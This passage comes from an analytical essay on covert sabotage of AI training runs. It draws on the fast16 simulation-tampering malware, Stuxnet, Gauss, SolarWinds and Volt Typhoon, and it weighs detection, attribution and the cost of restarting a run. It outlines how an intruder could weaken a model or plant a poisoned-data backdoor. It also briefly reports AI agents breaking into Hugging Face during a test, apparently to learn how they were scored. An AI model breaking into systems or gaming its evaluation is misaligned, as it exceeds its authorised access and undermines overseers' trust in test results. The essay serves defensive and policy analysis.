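Above that density, fast16 reported less pressure than the simulation had calculated. The reduction followed a straight line, from the true value at a density of 30 down to 1 per cent of it at 60:

reported pressure ÷ true pressure = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) ÷ 30.

At a density of 33 the program would report about 90 per cent of the true pressure, and at 45 about half. A graph of the results would therefore bend gradually instead of jumping. When Symantec simulated compression to a density of 33, the tampering made the metal appear to compress more than it would. The routine for AUTODYN worked similarly, but its lowest values ranged from 8 to 42 per cent of the true figure, depending on the version of the program.

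Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (April 2026), supports Symantec's reading. It found the same pattern, in which results stay correct up to a point, then fall in a straight line and level off. It couldn't establish what the numbers measured, but one reference value in fast16's settings was 19.0, close to uranium's ordinary density.

### How it kept up with updates and second opinions

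The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Symantec takes this as a sign that the operation went on for years and that the attackers followed their target's software updates. The rules for one older version seem to come after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then covered that version too. This explanation assumes that the attackers added the groups in order, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal.

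An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. But Fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same local network, so a colleague's computer might well have given the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS points out that a check on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. To keep Fast16 hidden, its designers stopped it from spreading beyond the local network and made it cancel its installation if it found any of about 18 security products.

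### Who wrote fast16, and whether it worked

Nobody has proved who wrote fast16. Its name appears in a US National Security Agency file leaked in 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, to help them avoid clashing with other countries' operations. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This shows that the agency knew of fast16 and didn't want its hackers to worry about it, which would fit an American or allied tool but doesn't prove that fast16 was one.

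Neither SentinelLABS nor Symantec blames a particular country, but the security specialist Bruce Schneier does. In Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), he calls the malware "probably US in origin" and says it was used against Iran. SentinelLABS cites public reporting that links LS-DYNA to research for Iran's suspected nuclear weapons programme, which makes Iran a plausible target, though many engineers elsewhere used the same software. *A Psychological Warfare to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, presents the disclosure itself as an American show of strength.

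The effect of fast16 is unproven too. None of these analyses identifies a failed test or a delayed weapon. Reversemode thought fast16 had probably worked. Symantec thought it would probably have delayed the construction of a weapon, but said it was unclear how the users had reacted. Because fast16 altered only single output values, an expert might have noticed that the pressure no longer agreed with the rest of the simulation. Engineers who noticed would probably have avoided building a faulty design, though they might still have lost months looking for the mistake.

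### What the designers had to know

Each feature of fast16 corresponds to something its designers knew or guessed about the people who would use the infected computers.

| What fast16 did | What its designers needed to know |
|---|---|
| Changed only a few simulation programs | Which programs the engineers used |
| Carried rules for nine or ten builds | Which versions they had installed, and when they changed them |
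| Acted only on explosions that compressed a very dense metal | What the engineers were designing |
| Reduced the pressure gradually | What a believable result looked like |
| Spread to neighbouring computers | Where the engineers might repeat a calculation |
| Stopped if it found certain security products | Which products might expose it |

An attacker who controlled one engineer's computer could have deleted the simulation files. Producing a believable wrong answer also required people who understood the physics of an implosion and the inner workings of two commercial programs. Reversemode considers an operation like this almost impossible unless the attackers know virtually every detail of how the target system works.

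Not all of that knowledge had to come from hacking. The designers could have bought the programs, read published physics, and learned from an informant or a sales record which version a laboratory used. But following a laboratory through several updates suggests they had a continuing source of information. An intelligence service that has watched a network for a year is therefore better placed to sabotage it than one that broke in yesterday, even if both have the same permissions.

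Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also followed long reconnaissance. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical study by the German engineer Ralph Langner, describes two attacks. One raised the pressure inside the centrifuges, and the other changed the speed of their rotors. Both required the attackers to understand the plant's equipment. In the announcement of a talk at the Hertie School, Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who reviewed Buchanan's book, treats Stuxnet as part of a series of secret campaigns over two decades. If fast16 was also aimed at Iran, it could be an earlier part of that series.

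### Why some scholars think cyber sabotage is hard

Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that turning access into a weapon is complex, which makes attack harder, and defence more practical, than most people assume. Lindsay also thought that cyber weapons help strong states more than weak ones. Many commentators drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Stuxnet, which they took as proof that software had become a cheap and powerful weapon.

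*A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters between Lindsay and Kello, gives some of his reasons. The US government had reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the staff, equipment and experience that the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords and known but unfixed flaws. The attackers still spent years on planning and reconnaissance, so breaking in was probably not the hardest part.

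Lucas Kello admired Stuxnet's stealth, but Lindsay replied that the need for stealth had also limited what the attackers could do. They designed Stuxnet to make enrichment less efficient. A more violent attack might have wrecked the plant, but it would have given them away. Anyone secretly weakening an AI model would face the same limit, because the more harm the tampering does, the sooner the engineers will start looking for a cause.

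In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, another scholar of cyber conflict, lists what states need to carry out such attacks: people, ways of exploiting flaws, tools, infrastructure and a suitable organisation. He gives most weight to the people. By that standard, a stolen login provides only a small part of the capability. A state that wanted to spoil a frontier run subtly would also need people who understood large-scale training, and most countries have few of them.

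Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a more general explanation. Attackers want speed, strong effects and control over what happens, he argued, but gaining more of one tends to leave them with less of the others. In a summary for Lawfare, he explained that attackers need time to learn how a system works, and that a victim who discovers them can neutralise the operation fairly easily by changing passwords, fixing the flaws and removing the malicious software. His evidence included five disruptive Russian operations in Ukraine, as he noted in *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute.

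Some writers think the limits are less firm. Jason Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several important factors in concluding that cyber operations were of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that operations which depend on secrecy become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, does give up speed for control and strong effects, but the cause is its organisation rather than the technology. The article argues that operations that now take weeks or months could take hours. If so, a state could reduce the delay by changing how it trains its hackers and who gives them orders. Those changes would help less against a target as specialised as an implosion simulation, because someone would still have to learn its details.

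### How much a saboteur would need to know about a training run

What an intruder needs to know depends on the kind of damage it wants to do. The table assumes the intruder already has an account that can make the necessary change.

| Aim | What the intruder also needs to know | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a job | Almost nothing | A restart from the last checkpoint |
| Destroy the saved checkpoints | Where the developer keeps every copy | Copies that the account can't reach |
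| Slow the run for weeks | Which variations in speed the engineers ignore | Close monitoring of every chip |
| Weaken the model without anyone noticing | How the code works and how the loss normally behaves | Forecasts, tests and older checkpoints |
| Plant a backdoor that survives to release | How later training changes the model, and how the developer tests it | Checks on the data and on the model itself |

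The claim that a spy is one command away from sabotage is therefore true of the first row of the table and sometimes of the second, but it becomes less accurate further down.

A spy inside a developer's systems could get some of this knowledge more easily than the designers of fast16 did. Those designers had to find the right places in the machine code of other companies' programs. A spy with an engineer's account can read the training source code, along with the engineers' settings, notes and messages about recent problems. A government that wanted only to follow the run would collect much of the same material, so it would also learn a good deal about how to sabotage the run.

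Much of the other software on a cluster is standard. Many developers use Linux, the open-source training software PyTorch and Nvidia's software for its chips. A foreign agency can install all of this on rented machines and rehearse an attack. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's, which are much harder to obtain than rented computers. Some Chinese developers train on Huawei chips, which use different software, so an American agency might find it harder to build a realistic copy. A small copy also can't show how 100,000 chips will behave together. The designers of fast16 probably had an easier time, because they could run LS-DYNA on an ordinary computer.

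Crude sabotage also does more harm at an AI cluster. If fast16 had deleted a simulation, the engineers could have run it again. But a training run takes months, and its checkpoints are the only record of the work so far. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the previous section, the computation costs $4.8 million a day. An intruder who destroyed every checkpoint on day 80 would wipe out $384 million of work without needing to understand how the model learns.

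A developer can guard against this fairly cheaply by keeping some checkpoints on storage that no account on the cluster can alter. If it saves one such copy a week, it could lose at most seven days of training, or about $34 million. The full training state of a trillion-weight model is 12 terabytes, so even daily copies for 90 days would need only about 1.1 petabytes. Meta had 240 petabytes of storage for training Llama 3.

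### Why subtle sabotage may be harder at a cluster

Fast16 needed nine or ten sets of rules to keep up with programs that its targets updated occasionally. A training team may change its code every day. If those changes disabled an intruder's payload once a week, the intruder would have to repair it about a dozen times during a 90-day run. Each repair would require new information from inside the cluster and give the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. The intruder could instead alter something that changes less often, such as the software on individual machines. The ByteDance intern's former colleagues say their engineers found altered software of this kind on a faulty machine.

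The case also shows that subtle sabotage is much easier for someone who already knows the target. If the colleagues' account is right, the intern didn't need years of reconnaissance because he already worked with the team and knew its software. A foreign service would have to gather the same knowledge from outside or recruit someone like him.

Frequent checkpoints limit the harm from tampering that engineers eventually discover. If an intruder begins to damage the model on day 30 and the engineers return to a clean checkpoint two days later, they lose $9.6 million of work, compared with $144 million if they don't find out until day 60. The sabotage's success therefore depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. The engineers can go back only if they have kept a clean checkpoint and can identify it.

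Developers also measure a run closely, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to keep the damage within the variation they expect. Midday heat, for example, changed the speed of Llama 3's training by 1 to 2 per cent. A saboteur who slowed the example run by 1 per cent might escape notice, but would cost the developer only about $4.3 million, far less than the reported budget for covert projects against Iran. Corruption may avoid this limit, because a well-made backdoor, such as one planted with poisoned data, need not change the speed or noticeably change the loss.

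A developer that repeats part of a training run to check for tampering may repeat the tampering too if it uses the same accounts, network and installed software. Fast16, for example, spread from machine to machine. The developer would learn more by using machines it had set up separately, with code from a protected copy.

### Are rival AI projects easy to sabotage?

The best-known claim that access is enough for sabotage comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, and believe that the "relative ease" of doing so will discourage such projects. They expect states to spy first to find targets, then tamper covertly and, if that fails, use open cyberattacks or missiles. They argue that the unpredictability of training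 would help to disguise tampering, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. But access to staff messages through Slack would not by itself let a spy alter a training run on a separate cluster. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that nobody knows whether such attacks would succeed. The developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or train the model elsewhere, and the threat of retaliation might deter the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, that large data centres are hard to hide underground, and that powerful states could block supplies of advanced chips for months or years. They add that fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer down. They make a convincing case that states could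 delay a rival, especially by physical attack or a blockade, but they say little about whether a state could quietly spoil a model. Fast16 and Stuxnet suggest that covert sabotage of this kind takes years of preparation. If Maschmeyer is right, it would also be least reliable in an emergency, when a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would most want it to work.

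## Can a defender tell what an implant was for?

Secret sabotage takes so much preparation that a saboteur may spend months inside a cluster reading code, settings and messages, as a spy would. A developer that finds an implant during those months has to work out its purpose from traces that either a spy or a saboteur could have left. No developer or government appears to have announced finding a foreign state inside an AI company's training systems, so the best evidence on how well investigators can judge an intruder's purpose comes from other kinds of network.

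### Known intrusions at AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder is not believed to have reached training data, algorithms or results. The New York Times, which revealed the breach more than a year later, reported that executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

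The theft from an AI data centre that Gladstone AI described to Perrigo might be a closer case, but Gladstone named no culprit and didn't say whether the thieves had reached a training run. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs. His comparison is a good reason to expect such intrusions, but it isn't evidence that one has happened. Linwei Ding and the ByteDance intern were insiders, and the people who took over Ray clusters mostly wanted free computing power.

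The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has broken in. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach but not the public, and a government that discovered foreign spies might prefer to watch them in secret.

### What an investigator can collect

Suppose a developer finds an implant on day 60 of a 90-day run. The table lists the evidence its investigators could look for.

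| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | What the recovered code can do | What the operators might have sent later |
| Location | What the intruder could see or touch from there | Whether that machine was the goal or a stop on the way |
| Rights obtained | The most the intruder could have done | Which of those powers it meant to use |
| Data moved out | That the intruder took information | Whether it wanted to follow the run or plan an attack |
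| Changes made | Tampering, if the change affects the model or halts the run | The purpose, if the change only hid the intruder or kept a way in |
| Length of stay | That the intruder was patient | What it was waiting for |

Large transfers are the easiest to interpret. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, told a congressional subcommittee that a Chinese group called APT41 took hundreds of gigabytes from more than 30 multinational firms, including designs for fighter jets, drugs and solar panels (Joyce, 2024, *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure Posed by Cyberattacks*). What the hackers took makes their purpose clear. But a spy who only follows a training run and a saboteur who is studying it may send out exactly the same few megabytes of logs.

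The evidence will probably also have gaps. An intruder with administrator rights can delete records, and one who uses an engineer's login leaves traces that look like the engineer's work. In 2023 hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the Secretary of Commerce. According to Joyce, Microsoft still could not say with certainty in May 2024 how the hackers had stolen the credentials they used. If investigators can't establish how an intruder got in, they may struggle even more to establish what the intruder planned to do.

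An implant's operators can send it a new payload later, so a defender who finds nothing but spying tools on day 60 learns only what the intruder had been doing up to then.

### Gauss and its locked payload

Sometimes investigators have the payload but can't read it. In August 2012 the Russian security company Kaspersky described Gauss, a spying program it believed a state had sponsored. The company had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May. Gauss stole browser passwords, online banking credentials and details of the computers it infected, according to Kaspersky (2012).

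Gauss also carried an encrypted payload. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how the designers kept outsiders from opening it. Software that decrypts its own files usually contains the key, so an analyst can find it. Gauss instead calculated the key from the names of folders and programs on the infected computer. The payload would run only where those names produced the right key, so it stayed locked on every machine except the intended target, including an analyst's. To slow down guessing, Gauss put each combination of names through a scrambling function 10,000 times before checking it.

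Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations without success and asked cryptographers for help. They could tell that the target had a program with an unusual name, beginning either with a special symbol or with a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. They also noted that the locked section was large enough to hold code like Stuxnet's for attacking industrial equipment. However, an elaborate spying tool could have filled the same space. Nobody appears to have published a decrypted copy since.

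Even with the key, analysts might learn what the code did but not whom it was meant to harm. Roel Schouwenberg, a Kaspersky researcher, said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that analysts who cracked the encryption would see the payload but would probably never learn which computer setup the attackers were looking for.

A developer that found a payload locked in this way would know that someone had taken great care to hide it. That is worrying, but a spy protecting an expensive new tool would take the same care.

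### How long it took to understand fast16

The designers of fast16, the malware that falsified physics simulations, did not lock their payload to one computer, but investigators still took years to understand it. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Accounts of the date differ, but Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* puts it in October 2017. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the file there in 2019, and he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually used AI to help work out what it did.

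When SentinelLABS published its findings on fast16 in April 2026, it reported that only one antivirus program on the site flagged the file, and with limited confidence. SentinelLABS knew by then that the file was a sabotage tool, but Symantec took another month to connect it to nuclear weapons research. Symantec's researchers told Zero Day that fast16 might also have targeted another program, which they could not identify.

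Experts still disagree about what harm its designers intended. SentinelLABS suggested that small errors could slow research, weaken engineered systems or even contribute to a catastrophe. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, doubts that wrong figures would have ended up in a real device. He thinks the designers wanted engineers to believe their tests were failing, so that they would waste time and become discouraged.

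Encouragingly, once analysts understood fast16's payload, they had no serious doubt that it was for sabotage. But that took about seven years after Guerrero-Saade found it, and a training run lasts only months. A developer might be faster because it would know its own software, whereas the fast16 researchers had to search for the programs the malware was meant to alter. AI tools for analysing code have also improved, and SentinelLABS has since turned the case into a test of whether AI models can carry out the whole analysis on their own.

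### The argument over SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers hid code in updates to Orion, network management software made by the American company SolarWinds. The updates reached about 18,000 customers. The intrusion lasted much of a year before the security company FireEye discovered it in December.

In January 2021 the American agencies investigating the hack said they believed it "was, and continues to be, an intelligence gathering effort", according to CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). The hackers had taken further action in the systems of only a small fraction of the customers. At that point, this group included fewer than ten US government agencies. In April the White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Its *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) described a broader danger, saying that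 the SVR had gained "the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems".

These statements are compatible, since the first is about what the hackers were trying to do and the second about what they could have done. Much of the public argument mixed the two. Senator Dick Durbin called the intrusion "virtually a declaration of war", according to emptywheel's *The Hack or Attack Debate*. The law professor Jack Goldsmith replied that the United States had no principled basis for complaint. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was "not 'espionage as usual'", but he was objecting to its recklessness, as Axios' *Microsoft president* (2020) reported.

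Two former officials disagreed more directly about the hack's purpose in CBS News' *The threats arising from the massive SolarWinds hack*. Richard Clarke, once the White House's senior adviser on cybersecurity, called it "preparation of the battlefield". He pointed out that the Russians had installed extra back doors (hidden ways to return) and argued that in a crisis they could use these to wipe software at thousands of companies. He guessed that for every back door investigators found in a critical network, the Russians had probably placed five or six.

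Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, thought the Russians mainly wanted to know what officials in American departments were thinking. He had seen no sign that they had planted anything destructive. But he added that they would not need to, because they could keep the back doors, stay hidden, and decide what to do when a need arose.

Clarke's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a spy who expects to lose one way in also has good reason to install spares. Alexander's doesn't either, because intruders planning a later attack would avoid leaving destructive code where someone might find it. Clarke and Alexander largely agreed about what the hackers' access allowed, though they disagreed about what the hackers intended.

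In *The SolarWinds hack* (February 2021), Juliet Skingsley, a researcher at Chatham House in London, classified the intrusion by what the hackers had changed. She wrote that nothing suggested they had altered or deleted victims' data or caused physical damage. If that remained so, she argued, the intrusion was espionage, which international law does not prohibit in itself, and the United States had few lawful ways to retaliate. She still considered the motive unclear, and suggested that the hackers might also have wanted to destroy Americans' trust in their own systems, which they could have done without altering any data.

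The hackers altered SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' networks. Altered software is therefore not enough to prove sabotage. Investigators also have to find out what the alteration was meant to do.

### Why American agencies thought Volt Typhoon was preparing an attack

The agencies reached a much firmer conclusion about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. In February 2024 they assessed "with high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It had broken into organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies wrote that its choice of targets and its behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage".

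Their reasoning about the targets is fairly easy to reconstruct, though they did not give it in detail. Some of the victims were small organisations that supply essential services. A local water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government for years, but cutting off its water could cause panic. Other victims were in Guam, which has American air and naval bases that would be important in a war over Taiwan, as Joyce explained. An intruder's presence in a target of little value to a spy suggests preparation for disruption.

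This test works less well for communications companies, which carry other people's calls and messages and so have always attracted spies. For those victims, the agencies' case depends more on how the intruders behaved.

CISA's advisory describes hackers who did very little once inside, though they kept access to some networks for at least five years. They repeatedly took fresh copies of the passwords, in one case probably from three servers over four years, but security companies say they took no other data. They tested whether they could reach industrial equipment, and in one network they got into a control system and could have reached another. They also deleted selected records of their activity and may have avoided using stolen logins outside office hours.

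None of these habits alone would prove much, because spies also delete records and keep passwords up to date. But spies normally take the information they came for, so years of careful access to a water company with almost nothing taken are hard to explain as spying.

### Why that reasoning fails at a training cluster

A training cluster holds the logs, code and checkpoints that a rival's spies would want to read, and it is also where a saboteur could ruin the model. A defender who finds an intruder there can therefore tell little about the intruder's purpose from its location alone.

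A calculation with invented figures shows how large the difference is. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 per cent chance that an intruder has planned sabotage and an 80 per cent chance that it is a spy. Suppose also that saboteurs choose a water utility with probability 0.5 and spies with probability 0.05. Of every 100 intruders, 20 are saboteurs, of whom 10 choose a utility, and 80 are spies, of whom 4 do. When the investigator finds an intruder at a utility, the chance of planned sabotage is therefore 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent. This is an example of Bayes' rule:

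chance of sabotage = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71.

Now suppose the investigator finds that an intruder has administrator rights on a training cluster. Almost any serious intruder would want them, so assume that 95 per cent of saboteurs and 90 per cent of spies would have them. That leaves 19 saboteurs and 72 spies out of the original 100, so the chance of sabotage is 19 in 91, or about 21 per cent. This is barely higher than the original 20 per cent, even though administrator rights would allow terrible damage.

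The table adds three more findings, also with invented probabilities. Each row starts again from 20 per cent.

| Finding | Probability if sabotage is planned | Probability if the intruder is a spy | Chance of planned sabotage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at a water utility | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Administrator rights on a cluster | 0.95 | 0.9 | 21% |
| Implant in the cluster's cooling controls | 0.3 | 0.03 | 71% |
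| Payload built to damage the run | 0.3 | 0.005 | 94% |
| No such payload found | 0.7 | 0.995 | 15% |

An investigator can't make up for weak evidence simply by collecting more of it. If the starting chance of sabotage is 20 per cent, the evidence as a whole must be four times as likely under sabotage as under spying to raise that chance to 50 per cent. Administrator rights are only 1.06 times as likely under sabotage, so the investigator would need 26 independent findings of that strength. In practice the findings wouldn't be independent, because an intruder who steals an engineer's login gets its rights, its location and the ability to read the code together. These amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

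The target test works better if investigators apply it to individual parts of the site. A rival would learn almost nothing about how good the model is from the cooling controls, so an implant there is a stronger sign of planned disruption. The agencies had a similar worry about Volt Typhoon, whose access could have let it interfere with the air conditioning in server rooms.

But a spy might pass through the cooling network on the way to the cluster, or hide in it because nobody looks there. The servers' management controllers would be a good hiding place for the same reason.

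This version of the test also only helps identify saboteurs who want to stop the run. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor or secretly weaken the model needs access to its data, code and checkpoints, which a spy also wants to read.

### When the intruder hasn't decided

The calculation assumes that every intruder already has a purpose, but an intelligence service may break in before deciding whether to do more than watch. Alexander's description of the SolarWinds hackers is consistent with this. They may have wanted the implant for access and planned to decide later how to use it.

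A government's aims in hacking can also change. According to TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), American officials said that Chinese hacking had shifted in recent years from a focus on espionage to preparing for possible attacks on infrastructure. They were describing China's activity in general, so this doesn't show that the purpose of any particular implant changed. But an investigator who based an initial estimate of the chance of sabotage on older cases would have set it too low.

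Suppose that 20 of 100 intruders plan sabotage and the other 80 are spies, and that a crisis then leads governments to order a quarter of the spies to attack. There would now be 40 saboteurs. An investigator who had correctly identified every intruder's purpose before the crisis would still have missed half of the attacks. If even a correct identification can go out of date, it is hard to reject Buchanan's argument that defenders must treat spying as a threat.

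### Evidence that could settle it

The clearest physical evidence of planned sabotage would be a payload built to damage a training run. With the figures in the table, finding one raises the probability that the intruder planned sabotage from 20 to 94 per cent. Failing to find one lowers it only to 15 per cent, because many saboteurs would not have installed a payload yet.

This evidence is strong only if spies rarely carry such a payload, but the National Research Council committee thought officials might routinely add attack functions to spying tools. If one spy in ten carried such a payload, instead of one in 200, finding it would raise the chance of planned sabotage only to 43 per cent. Investigators would know that the intruder had the means to attack, but not whether anyone intended to use them.

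Altered training data, code or checkpoints can be stronger evidence if investigators can work out what the change does. A hundred new documents that all contain the same strange phrase would be hard to explain as an accident, but a changed learning rate might be an engineer's mistake or a reasonable decision that nobody wrote down. Investigators also need an untouched copy for comparison. The evidence appears only after the sabotage has begun.

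An intruder's plans, orders and messages can reveal the purpose of an intrusion before it causes any damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

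To get a foreign intelligence service's records, an outsider usually has to steal them, find an informant or wait for a leak, and a leak may contain only part of the answer. Guerrero-Saade first learned of fast16 from the leaked National Security Agency file, but could not tell from it who had written the malware or why.

A private developer can't lawfully break into a foreign agency's computers, so it would depend on its own government for evidence of this kind. Joyce said American investigators had combined foreign intelligence with companies' data to uncover Volt Typhoon. He did not describe that intelligence, and governments rarely do, because describing it could reveal how they got it. Without that evidence in public, the accused state can more easily dismiss the conclusion. A Chinese report published by China Daily (2024) rejected the American account of Volt Typhoon and accused the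 United States and its allies of spying on China, Germany and internet users around the world.

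## What does a defender do when it cannot tell?

A developer that finds an intruder usually has to act before it knows what the intruder wanted. Suppose engineers find an implant on day 60 of a 90-day run. The run uses the same 100,000-chip cluster as before, which costs $4.8 million a day. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | What it costs | What the intruder learns | What the developer learns |
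|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the intruder at once | Little computation | That someone has found it | Little more than it already knew |
| Watch the intruder | More stolen data, and more work that may be spoiled | Nothing, if the watchers are careful | What it reads, and perhaps its other ways in |
| Pause the run | $4.8 million a day | Probably that someone has found it | The state of the cluster while nothing changes |
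| Return to a checkpoint from day 40 | $96 million | That the developer distrusts the later ones | Whether the loss follows the same path again |
| Start again | $288 million and a 60-day delay | That the developer distrusts the whole run | The same, for the whole run |
| Protest or retaliate | Secrets about how it finds intruders, and the risk of a reply | That a government blames it | How the accused government answers |

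A developer can combine several of these, for example by watching the intruder for a few days, then removing them and going back to an older checkpoint.

Removing an intruder quickly stops the theft, but an intruder with other ways in may return. One that has already prepared a destructive payload may also use it when it sees its access disappearing. Watching first might reveal those other routes, but it also gives the intruder time to copy the model. At 100 megabits per second, copying a trillion weights takes 44 hours, so a thief could finish during two days of observation. The developer could restrict outgoing data while it watches, though the intruder might notice.

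Pausing for two weeks wastes $67 million of computation. Continuing wastes that amount only if the developer later discards the work, so a pause is the worse choice if the cost of the chips is all that matters. The reason to pause is to prevent further theft or tampering and to preserve evidence. Engineers could use the idle chips to repeat parts of the run and check for an intruder, but the results would be harder to trust because the intruder may still be in the cluster.

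### The doubt that remains

After an ordinary break-in, staff can wipe the infected machines and reinstall each program from its maker's copy. A new model has no such copy, because the only version came from the suspect cluster. Even if the intruder only read logs, the developer can't prove it by examining the model, since no test rules out a backdoor.

Tests can still reduce the doubt. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone altered the weights. (This is a different quantity from the chance that the intruder was planning sabotage, since a saboteur may not have started yet.) Suppose also that the developer's tests catch half of all such alterations and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is corrupt falls to

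(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 per cent.

To get it down to 1 per cent, the tests would have to catch about 96 per cent of alterations. Researchers can measure that rate for backdoors they planted themselves, but not for those a foreign intelligence service might design.

An intruder who changes nothing can therefore do a good deal of harm just by being found. If the developer restarts the run as a precaution, it loses almost as much as if a saboteur had deleted every checkpoint. A state could in principle leave an implant for its rival to find, though it would lose its own ability to monitor the run.

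### When does it pay to repeat the run?

At the assumed $2 an hour for each chip, repeating 60 days of training on this cluster costs

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days × $2 = $288 million.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the weights are corrupt, and repeating the run would remove the corruption, the developer avoids the resulting loss in one case out of five. Repeating pays only if

loss from hidden corruption > $288 million ÷ 0.2 = $1.44 billion.

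The answer depends heavily on the starting guess. If the starting guess is a 5 per cent chance, the loss would have to exceed $5.76 billion. At 50 per cent, it would have to exceed only $576 million.

A company selling a writing assistant would probably lose less than $1.44 billion from a hidden flaw. The same kind of flaw in a model that writes software for banks and power companies could do far more damage. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites an estimate of $10 billion for the worldwide cost of NotPetya, malware that spread through multinational companies in 2017. If a backdoor made an attack of that size possible, repeating the run would be worthwhile whenever the chance of corruption exceeded 2.9 per cent.

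But most of that $10 billion would fall on the developer's customers and others. A company that counts only its own losses might release a model that its government would want retrained.

The calculation also assumes that repeating the run works, which it would not if the intruder had poisoned the stored data. If half of the 20 per cent risk lies in the data, the break-even loss doubles to $2.88 billion. The calculation leaves out some costs too, such as sales lost to a late release. At an invented $10 million a day, a 60-day delay adds $600 million to the cost of repeating the run, which raises the original break-even loss from $1.44 billion to $4.44 billion.

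### What good records save

A developer that knows when the intruder arrived, and has an intact checkpoint from before then, needs to repeat much less of the training run. The table uses the same 20 per cent chance of corruption and leaves out the cost of delay.

| What the developer can prove | Days to repeat | Cost | Loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about when the intruder arrived | 60 | $288 million | $1.44 billion |
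| The intruder arrived on day 40 | 20 | $96 million | $480 million |
| The intruder could change files only from day 55 | 5 | $24 million | $120 million |

To prove any of this, the developer needs access logs and checkpoints that the intruder could not have rewritten. For the last row, it also needs a record of when each account gained permission to change files. With all of these, caution becomes a small enough burden that a company might choose it without government pressure.

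Trustworthy records of the data and code also let the developer check a sample before deciding. Repeating a random 50 of 1,000 segments, as in the earlier audit example, would cost $14.4 million here. If an intruder had interfered with 100 of the segments, the sample would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so a clean result would cut the chance of corruption from 20 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the intruder had interfered with only ten, a clean result would cut it only to 13 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting tampering that goes on for days than a single brief change.

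### Protest or retaliate?

The developer's government also has to decide whether to respond. A 2021 article in War on the Rocks argued that the response should fit the kind of operation. It recommended better defences after espionage, such as the SolarWinds hack, and a signal to the other side after covert action, such as election interference. A government that can't tell which kind of intrusion it faces can still improve its defences, but a signal meant for saboteurs may look excessive if the intruder was a spy.

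*Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends swifter and proportionate responses, including economic, diplomatic and even covert ones, to intrusions that fall short of force. It also advises governments to balance deliberate vagueness against credible warnings about their red lines.

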